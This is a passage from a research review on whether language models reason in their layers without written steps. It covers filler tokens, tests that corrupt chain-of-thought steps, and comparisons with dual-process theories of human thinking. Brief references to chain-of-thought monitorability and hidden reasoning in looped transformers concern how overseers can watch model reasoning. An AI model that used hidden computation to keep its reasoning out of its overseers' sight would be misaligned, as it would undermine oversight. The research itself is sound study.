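Some models calculate better when meaningless text follows the question. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* tested this on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down. The prompt contained the expression once, ten times in a row, or once followed by the numbers from 1 to 100. The model then had to answer immediately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

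| Model | Once | Ten times | Once, then counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |

The low figure for Gemini 3 Pro with counting may be an artefact of the scoring. Gemini models returned reasoning more often with some kinds of filler, and Greenblatt counted those responses as wrong.

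The numbers from 1 to 100 contain nothing about the problem, so any help must come from the hidden states computed at their positions. A reader's comment on the Redwood Research blog explains that each filler token goes through all the layers, where attention gives it access to the question, so the network can do some of the work there. When the model produces its answer, attention collects the results. The filler has to come after the question because a token can't draw on later ones. Repeating the question probably helps because every word of the second copy can draw on the whole problem, while the opening words of the first copy are processed without access to the rest.

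Filler lets the network do more computation in parallel, which should help most when a problem has parts that don't depend on each other. It doesn't make the network deeper, because unlike a written intermediate result, it carries nothing back to the bottom layer. It is less clear why counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions with three links, since a model has to follow those links in order.

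Extra computation is a better explanation for the gain from filler than the wording of the prompt. The prompt with filler described the extra tokens as space to process the problem, which might have improved accuracy by implying that the question deserved care. But when the filler grew from 30 to 100 numbers, the wording hardly changed, and Opus 4.5's accuracy still rose from 56.5 to 58.7 percent. On the competition problems, rows of dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting. Extra computation is also consistent with the gain from long filler on factual questions.

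*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, from Redwood Research, reports that the older models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better with filler tokens, and that Claude 3 Opus was the first model in Greenblatt's tests to improve measurably. Some experiments use filler to check whether a gain comes from the content of written reasoning. If the model tested can't use filler, its score won't rise, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that extra computation helps no model.

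### Better prediction and deeper networks

Direct reasoning, meaning reasoning without written steps, seems to improve as models get better at predicting text. Researchers measure prediction with perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. Here they calculate it on ordinary text instead of the model's own answers, after the first stage of training, when the model has learned only to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity are better at direct reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation.

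A plausible reason is that writers leave steps out. To predict the word that follows a missing step, a model has to infer the step without writing it. But models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, so the correlation alone doesn't show which of these differences matters.

OpenAI also found that some changes to a network's architecture improve direct reasoning. Looped transformers, which send each token through the same layers several times, could do this. Looping lets a model carry out more dependent steps before it writes anything than its number of layers would otherwise allow. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way.

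### Changing one written step

Experimenters can test whether written steps affect a model's answer by changing one step and checking whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. In mathematics problems, they changed a number or an operation. In the other questions, they inserted a false statement, such as one that confidently asserted a wrong answer or ruled out the right one.

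The model could ignore the false step, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of continuations in which the model followed the false step. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| MMLU | 22.3 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

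Before any changes, Gemma's accuracy was 86.5 percent on GSM8K, 74.8 on MMLU and 57.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, so it followed false steps more often on the benchmarks where it was less accurate. Llama was less accurate and more easily misled. The DeepSeek model, which was trained on the output of a reasoning model, mostly recovered even on benchmarks where its accuracy was low. That fits the earlier finding that reasoning models are better at correcting their own mistakes.

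The comparison between sets is flawed because only GSM8K had altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore inserted false statements into GSM8K solutions too, and Gemma followed 6.5 percent of them. They also altered numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, and Gemma followed 64.5 percent. Across all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8 percent of the variation that their statistical model explained, and the kind of change for 0.8 percent. But the kind of change did matter on the hard arithmetic. There, Gemma followed only 18.6 percent of the false statements, which are easier to ignore than a wrong number that the next step uses.

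Marking errors exaggerate the trend. Two people checked a random sample and found that Gemma followed the false step in 24 percent of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, 15 percent on MMLU and none on GSM8K. The best evidence is the comparison within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of change were the same across subjects. The rate ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in global facts.

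Global facts is a surprising subject to rank first, since its questions mostly require recall. Gemma probably accepted the false statement because it had low confidence in the fact. If so, its answer depended on the text even though the question didn't require a chain of steps. The test measures how easily a written step can change an answer, which is different from whether the model needed to write one.

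The opposite result also needs careful interpretation. Jia and Mu call the reasoning on easy tasks decorative because the model gets the right answer despite a false step. But the model keeps writing after that step and can redo the calculation from the question. Llama 3.1 8B still answered correctly after a false step in nearly nine out of ten cases on GSM8K, although Sprague and colleagues had found that it solved few of these problems without written steps. This suggests that the model needed to write out a solution but usually didn't depend on any single step being correct.

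The experiment also shows that a probe can predict what a model will do without identifying what causes it. A probe on Gemma's hidden states predicted with 86 percent accuracy whether the model would follow a false step. But when Jia and Mu pushed the hidden states in the direction the probe had found, the behaviour didn't change, and random directions did no worse. Pushing along eight directions at once corrected 14 of 57 answers at the strongest setting.

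### Copying the stated answer

Another kind of test gives the model a complete worked solution with some steps corrupted, then asks for the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that such tests can mistake copying for reasoning. When Qwen 2.5 3B read correct solutions to GSM8K problems, it gave the right answer 97 percent of the time. Corrupting the first or middle third made no difference, but corrupting the last third reduced accuracy to 21 percent. The model may have been copying the answer from the last third rather than reasoning from the steps there.

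However, those solutions end with a line that states the answer. When Garcia removed only that line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 96 to 92 percent, instead of by 76 points. Most of the original loss therefore came from corrupting the stated answer rather than the reasoning before it.

Garcia then combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong final lines. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

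| Model | Reasoning in the solution | Right final line | Wrong final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Right | 100 | 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Wrong | 95 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Right | 100 | 35 |
| Qwen3-8B | Wrong | 99 | 5 |

Both models mostly repeated the final line. Correct reasoning made them only slightly less likely to repeat a wrong one. In separate tests that paired correct reasoning with a wrong final line, two models with about 7 billion parameters followed the line at least 98 percent of the time, a 14-billion-parameter model 30 percent, and a 32-billion-parameter model 1 percent. Larger models may be less likely to follow a wrong line, but the tests of the two largest used a different version of the problems and only 100 questions each.

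A model that copies its answer from a finished solution may still need the steps when it writes the solution itself. Garcia tested when answers become settled during generation and found that fewer than 5 percent were settled early, so most took shape as the model wrote. Without a worked solution, Qwen 2.5 3B answered only 6 percent of the GSM8K problems. When it was given a solution with the final line removed, corrupting any one third of that solution lowered its accuracy by at most 6 points, so the whole solution helped far more than any single part.

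Early steps can be essential when no line states the answer. Garcia wrote 60 problems whose solutions define the important quantities at the start and never restate the result. Corrupting the first third of each solution reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80 to 3 percent, while corrupting the last third reduced it only to 70 percent.

Jia and Mu avoid most of this problem by deleting everything after the altered step, including the final line. Some of the false statements they insert name a wrong answer, which a model could copy. But on MMLU, Gemma followed all five kinds of false statement about equally often, including those that name no answer, so copying can't explain the whole effect.

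### What a reasoning gain of zero can mean

If written steps don't raise accuracy on a task, the task may require no inference, or the model may do the inference in its layers. The second explanation is likely for MuSiQue, where written steps brought no gain. A model that answers MuSiQue questions directly must usually link the facts without writing, though it may instead have found a shortcut or memorised the answer.

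Experimenters can often tell these cases apart by making the questions gradually harder. If direct accuracy falls with each added link, as in Greenblatt's tests, this suggests that the model is inferring the answer but reaching the limit of what it can infer without writing. Accuracy that doesn't change with difficulty suggests memorised answers, as it did for Opus 4.5 on the popular mathematics sets.

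The same ambiguity affects the proposed division of labour in search. Jedidi and colleagues' largest reranker did better on BRIGHT when it answered directly, but it may have inferred the connections between questions and documents without writing those inferences down. Its success shows that selection can work without written reasoning, but not that selection needs no reasoning.

A list of tasks that need written steps also goes out of date. GPT-4, a 2023 model, needed written steps for about nine in ten questions with two links, while Gemini 3 Pro needs them for four in ten. Training a model on its own reasoned answers can further increase how much it can reason without writing out the steps. In Greenblatt's tests, the most recent of which used models from late 2025, models still could not answer questions with four links directly.

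## Where the comparison with human thinking holds and where it fails

If a model's direct answers resemble fast human thinking, the model should make the same intuitive errors as people, and writing out steps should help it avoid them. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested this on 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*.

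### Trick questions

The researchers wrote 150 new problems like the bat-and-ball problem. In one example, from an earlier version of the paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40 cents. The researchers also wrote 50 questions with a false assumption, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The church is in Barcelona, so a model that only named Antoni Gaudí had missed the mistake. They counted this as being misled by the question only if the model could say where the church is when asked separately.

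The smallest models mostly gave other wrong answers, such as "a lot". On the mathematical problems, they gave the tempting answer less than 5 percent of the time. The rate was 21 percent for a medium-sized version of GPT-3 and between 70 and 90 percent for the largest versions, compared with 55 percent for people. A model apparently has to understand a problem fairly well before it can make the human mistake, but ChatGPT almost never made it.

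| Who answered | Mathematical problems: right (%) | Mathematical problems: tempting answer (%) | False assumptions: right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 | 18 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 74 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 88 |
| People | 38 | 55 | 26 |

The ChatGPT models also wrote out steps for most of the mathematical problems, while GPT-3 had given only brief answers. To test whether the steps mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra. Its share of tempting but wrong answers fell from 80 to 29 percent, but its share of right answers rose only from 5 to 28 percent. In more than half of the cases where the steps kept GPT-3 from giving the tempting answer, it made a different mistake.

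They then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explanation. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell by 7 points, to 88 percent, and it gave the tempting answer to 10 percent of the problems. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed. Stopping the models from writing out their steps therefore brought back some of the human mistakes in ChatGPT-4, but both models still solved most of the problems they had solved before.

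Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that these models had developed good intuitions, as people can through practice. To show that practice could have this effect, they gave GPT-3 30 solved examples before each problem, and its accuracy on problems of the potato-and-camera kind rose from 0 to 78 percent. These problems are all solved by subtracting the difference from the total and halving the result. A model that has seen enough of them in training could apply this formula to new objects and prices, so writing new problems doesn't rule out help from the training data. The researchers acknowledge that some models may have solved such problems from memory.

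*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) tested this by changing what the problems required. In one problem, people work together, so the number of people affects how much they produce. In the changed version, they walk together, and the number of people doesn't affect how far they go. Claude 3's accuracy on problems of this type fell from 62 to 22 percent. Across the models, 52.8 percent of the wrong answers still used the number of people in the calculation, because the models applied the method they had learned for the familiar problem.

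Memorised formulas can't easily explain the improvement on questions with false assumptions, because these questions have no common solution. GPT-3's accuracy on them also rose from 18 to 54 percent when the prompt included an instruction to check for invalid assumptions. This is good evidence that a model can encode a fact but fail to use it until something in the prompt makes it relevant.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a short answer is an intuitive one. Kosinski told Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, that the models have no "internal reasoning loops" and can only intuit the next word, so any answer without written steps would have to come from something like System 1. But later models can carry out several dependent steps in their layers before they write anything, and halving a difference takes only two.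 A right answer without written steps could therefore come from a practised formula or from an unwritten calculation, and we can't determine which from the trick questions.

### Training a model towards one style

Ziabari and colleagues trained models to prefer either answers that follow a mental shortcut or answers that reason past it. The training questions were about topics such as diets, job interviews and travel deals, and the tests were mostly arithmetic. If the training affected arithmetic too, that would suggest that the System 1 and System 2 labels describe something general. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, in percent, after training with direct preference optimization, one of the two methods they used.

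| Test | Trained towards System 1 | Before this training | Trained towards System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 98.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| AddSub | 80.8 | 82.5 | 89.9 |
| AQuA | 46.5 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| SingleEq | 77.2 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| SVAMP | 78.0 | 80.5 | 85.4 |
| Coin flips | 93.4 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Last letters | 83.8 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.8 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
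| StrategyQA | 68.2 | 67.6 | 60.9 |

On the first six tests, which are all arithmetic, the System 2 version did better than the System 1 version, including with Mistral 7B and with the second training method. The System 1 version always did better on the two commonsense tests in the last rows. This consistent pattern is what we would expect from the comparison with people.

The sizes of the effects are harder to reconcile with the comparison with human thinking. System 2 training helped Llama most on AddSub, a set of simple addition and subtraction problems, and added less than a point on GSM8K, whose solutions are longer. If the training had made Llama better at deliberation, its score should have risen more on GSM8K than on AddSub. Llama probably already wrote out steps on GSM8K, since telling it to think step by step changed its score there by less than a tenth of a point.

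System 1 models did better on commonsense questions mostly because System 2 training lowered scores. System 1 training never raised a commonsense score by more than 1.4 points, and the 7-point gap on StrategyQA shrank to 0.4 points with the second training method. Ziabari and colleagues found that the System 2 models used words such as "might" and "possibly" more often, while the System 1 models more often gave a definite answer on commonsense questions. StrategyQA accepts only yes or no, so a model that discusses both sides may score lower just because it is slow to commit to an answer.

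They also trained seven models on mixtures of the two styles. Accuracy changed gradually with the mixture, and they take this as evidence that the styles lie on a spectrum. But average accuracy would also change gradually if the models had two separate styles and used them in varying proportions. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether individual answers are intermediate in style or each close to one of the two extremes.

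### How long people and models think

On harder problems, people take longer and reasoning models write more. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (Andrea de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's response times with the number of tokens models wrote on the same problems, which came from seven kinds of reasoning task. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while puzzles that involved inferring how one coloured grid turns into another took the most of each.

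*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between the average length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and people's average response time across the seven tasks. Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57, which means that reasoning length accounts for about a third of the variation in how long people took. The within-task figure is more informative because the cross-task one depends on only seven points and could reflect any broad difference between the tasks.

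The result also holds outside puzzles. In *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, Davidson (2025) found that three leading models wrote longer reasoning for the moderation decisions that took people longer. People and models also took longer when Davidson held important variables constant, which probably made the decisions harder.

Several researchers have questioned what the correlation means, in an exchange with de Varda's team that Hu and Wang summarise. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that a model may write at length about 2 + 2, and that changing its reasoning effort hardly affected accuracy on five of six tasks. They think models may simply have learned to be wordy. Dujmović gave the example of a bird and a car, which can behave alike in some respects without sharing a mechanism. De Varda's team replied that the similarity is in how people and models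 match their effort to a problem, and that the mechanisms may differ.

Hu and Wang added evidence that models write more in response to specific difficulties, not just out of a general habit of writing a lot. They tested two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss on kinds of arithmetic problems that differed in one respect, such as whether the sum required carrying a digit. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder kind. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the problems used numerals but not when they used words, and the larger model showed a similar pattern.

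Even so, reasoning length doesn't always follow difficulty. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to do a task that required both adding and squaring. It was also less accurate on the combined task. In Hu and Wang's experiment, the models wrote the most on "intuitive reasoning", a set of short stories about causes, and the least on arithmetic, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the popular labels.

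De Varda told MIT News that a reasoning model's written text often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the real computation probably takes place in some abstract form. De Varda's team doesn't treat the text as a record of the model's thinking. The correlation therefore supports only the claim that many of the same problems are demanding for both people and reasoning models.

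### Objections from psychology

The comparison also depends on how well the two systems describe people. Evans and Stanovich reject equating System 1 with error, but the experiments above partly assume that link. The trick questions were chosen so that the "intuitive" answer is wrong, and Ziabari and colleagues built their System 1 answers from a list of known biases. Neither design can show that fast answers are generally worse. ChatGPT-4's direct answers to the trick questions were also much better than people's.

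A deeper problem is that people's first intuition is sometimes right, so slow thinking has nothing to correct. In experiments by the psychologist Wim De Neys, people first answer quickly while holding something else in memory, then answer again with as much time as they like. Many of those who finally say that the ball costs 5 cents had already said so the first time.

De Neys also asks how a person knows when to start deliberating. If intuition produces only the answer of 10 cents, the person has no reason to doubt it, and if noticing the problem takes deliberation, the person must already be deliberating. De Neys proposes that several intuitions can arise at once, including logical ones. When two are about equally strong, the person feels uncertain and starts to deliberate. This account keeps a distinction between intuition and deliberation but drops the idea that some right answers can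 come only from deliberation.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber reject the idea of two mechanisms. As Chuma and colleagues explain their view, reasoning is a kind of intuition about reasons. A person senses that one claim supports another, just as they sense that a face is familiar. Mercier and Sperber think this ability developed so that people could persuade others and judge others' arguments, and they attribute to reasoning many of the biases that others blame on intuition.

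Others doubt that the typical features of each system occur together. In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that psychologists had not shown that four of them do so: whether a process is conscious, intended, effortful and controllable. These four properties allow 16 combinations, and for a two-type theory to hold, most mental processes must fall into just two of them. Solving the bat-and-ball problem is a mixed case because a person intends to work out the price but doesn't intend to replace the problem with an easier subtraction.

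Defenders of the two types have answers to these objections. Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing by its use of working memory and hypothetical thinking, so they don't need its other features to occur together. Their definition also allows intuitions to be correct. It could even hold despite Mercier and Sperber's objection, because someone who judges reasons intuitively may still need working memory to keep several reasons in mind. Kahneman, by contrast, wrote that he used the names of the two systems as a convenient way to describe what people do, and that the systems don't exist in the brain or anywhere else.

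The usual objection to the comparison is that a language model has only one process, which writes both the steps and the answer. If Mercier and Sperber are right, people are like that too. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) goes further and models a person as something like a language model that completes patterns. It treats a quick wrong answer to a trick question as a short continuation and a considered answer as a long one. Because the theory assumes that people work like language models, it can't also be evidence that they do. It also has its own division, between rules that a person holds in mind at the moment and habits stored in long-term memory.

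### One network and no separate monitor

A model uses the same weights with its thinking mode on and off, so System 1 and System 2 can't literally be separate parts of the model. But the same network could still meet Evans and Stanovich's definition in one mode and not the other.

A model can use its own text as working memory, but that text is more like a person's notes on paper, because the model can keep thousands of tokens of it available. Human working memory is small, and its limits cause much of the effort of deliberation. Hagendorff and colleagues also compare the model's written reasoning to a notepad.

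Hypothetical thinking, in which a person keeps a supposition separate from their beliefs, fits the comparison less well. Models often treat what they have written as established. The open models in Zhang's experiments relied more on their own description than on the picture, and Llama 3.1 8B often built on the false steps that Jia and Mu inserted. The newest models that Zhang tested did not do this, so it may be a weakness of particular models.

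Models also lack a separate part that watches the first answer and interrupts it. A reasoning model may write "wait" and correct itself, but it learned to write "wait" in the same way as any other word. Whether a model reasons usually depends on its training or on a user or router turning thinking on. De Neys's theory suggests a more natural trigger, uncertainty between competing first answers. One measure that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested, the margin between a model's two most likely tokens, is close to such a trigger, but it didn't work reliably for every model.

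An engineer can build a system with two separate parts, as Sun and colleagues did with the search system JevGPT. The labels "System 1" and "System 2" correctly describe such a design, whether or not the division helps.

Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, tested this inside a language model. One network, meant as System 1, writes the text. A second, meant as System 2, reads the first network's internal state and returns a few vectors (lists of numbers), which the first network uses before it continues. The reasoning is supposed to happen in these vectors instead of in words. For comparison, the researchers trained a single network with the same number of extra vectors and about half as many trainable parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent on school mathematics and on ProsQA, a set of logic questions.

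| Design | GPT-2, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA | Qwen3, GSM8K | Qwen3, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks, only the second trained | 16.5 | 52.6 | 22.4 | 81.0 |
| Two networks, trained together | 31.5 | 99.0 | 38.6 | 99.5 |
| One network with extra vectors | 26.5 | 97.7 | 38.5 | 99.5 |

With Qwen3, the single network did as well as the best two-part design except on a set of five general tests, where it averaged 40.7 percent and the two-part design averaged 49.4 percent. That gap is hard to interpret because further training had lowered Qwen3's scores on these tests. With GPT-2, the single network was 5 points behind on GSM8K, but the two-part design had twice as many parameters to train. On the five general tests, the two versions of GPT-2 were less than half a point apart.

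The vectors showed little specialisation after general training. The directions in which one vector varied captured about 99 percent of the variation in another, so they carried largely overlapping information. Coda-Forno and colleagues then penalised this overlap and tested the model on Countdown, which requires combining numbers to reach a target, such as making 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7 (55 + 36 − 7 − 19). Accuracy with 16 vectors rose from 51.1 to 62.6 percent. However, the penalty did not consistently improve results on GSM8K, and it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

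Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that current two-part designs mostly add computation, but they don't think this refutes the idea of two systems. The Countdown result gives their view some support, because the second network became more useful once training forced its vectors apart. Both models were also very small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters.

### Whether the labels predicted the results

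Calling a task System 1 or System 2 helps explain a result only if someone can choose the label before seeing that result. Otherwise, the label may just restate whether written steps helped. The proposed division of labour in search is a fair test, because people can state in advance that only query formulation should need written reasoning.

For queries, the prediction was at least partly right about BRIGHT but wrong about Wang and colleagues' trained Qwen models, which found more of the relevant medical studies when they didn't reason first. Practice may explain the second result by turning a System 2 task into a System 1 task, but then the labels fit either result unless their defenders also say how much practice is enough.

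The prediction about selection was right for rerankers that judge one passage at a time, but partly because their scores were all-or-nothing, which has little to do with intuition. It was wrong for some rerankers that order whole lists, and the System 1 and System 2 labels don't distinguish between judging a single passage and ordering a list of 20.

The prediction failed for recall, because thinking helped models produce many facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. People do something similar when they go through the alphabet to remember a name, so recall isn't always automatic in people either.

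Research on human thinking has helped predict at least once where chain-of-thought would hurt models. Liu and colleagues took six tasks from that research, and chain-of-thought made models worse on three of them. But the System 1 and System 2 labels don't explain why it was those three.

### Other descriptions of the same results

At least three descriptions that don't mention human thinking compete with the System 1 and System 2 labels. The first compares the number of dependent steps a task requires with the number a network can carry out in its layers. The second is based on locality, meaning whether the relevant things appeared together in the training data. The third treats deliberation as a habit that a model learns in training, including when to write steps and what to put in them. The table compares what each would have led a researcher to expect.

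| Result | System 1 and System 2, as popularly understood | Dependent steps | Locality of training data | Learned habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps help greatly with long calculations | Expected | Expected | Expected if the whole problem is unfamiliar | No clear prediction |
| They help greatly with linking two facts from separate documents | Unclear, since the task mixes recall and reasoning | Not expected, since two steps fit in the layers | Expected | No clear prediction |
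| They help with recalling a single fact | Not expected | Not expected | Partly expected, if related facts lead to the answer | No clear prediction |
| Trained models write good medical queries without them | Not expected | Possible, since a model can find synonyms in parallel | Possible | Expected |
| They help with ranking lists mainly after reinforcement learning | Not expected | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Expected |

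Some of these verdicts have the same weakness as the labels, because the results were known before anyone filled in the table. But two of the descriptions also passed tests that were run after they were published. Feng and colleagues published their theorems on depth in 2023, more than two years before Greenblatt's tests of added dependent steps. Prystawski and colleagues published the locality account the same year, before Balesni and colleagues' experiments with invented facts.

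The research on thinking time best supports the idea of a learned habit. Hu and Wang set their two models to low, medium and high reasoning effort. The setting hardly changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic, and the correlation with human response times stayed almost the same. They conclude that a model learns in training how to divide its effort among problems, and that the setting only caps that effort. They also report earlier work in which models learned to reason by imitating a reasoning model's text. These models still wrote long reasoning, but its average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. How a model learns to deliberate therefore seems to affect how well it matches its effort to the problem.

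The experiment on effort is weaker evidence than the one on imitation. If a setting barely changes how much a model writes, it can't show how the correlation would change if the model wrote much more or much less. The statistical tests were also inconclusive. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin got better rankings from the same two models when they raised the effort setting from low to medium, so the setting does matter on some tasks.

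A learned habit explains when a model writes steps but not why the steps help. Explaining that requires one of the other two descriptions, depending on the task. To tell these two apart, a researcher could train a model on invented facts, then vary the number of links in each question and, separately, whether the linked facts appear in the same document. If depth is the obstacle, accuracy on direct answers should fall with each added link, and if locality is the obstacle, it should fall with each change of document. Karmim and colleagues' invented biographies come close to this design.

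None of the three descriptions specifies which wrong answer a model will give. But a researcher who knew Frederick's work and compared the model with people would have predicted the wrong answer of 40 cents to the potato and camera problem. The large GPT-3 models gave the tempting wrong answer to such problems even more often than people did.
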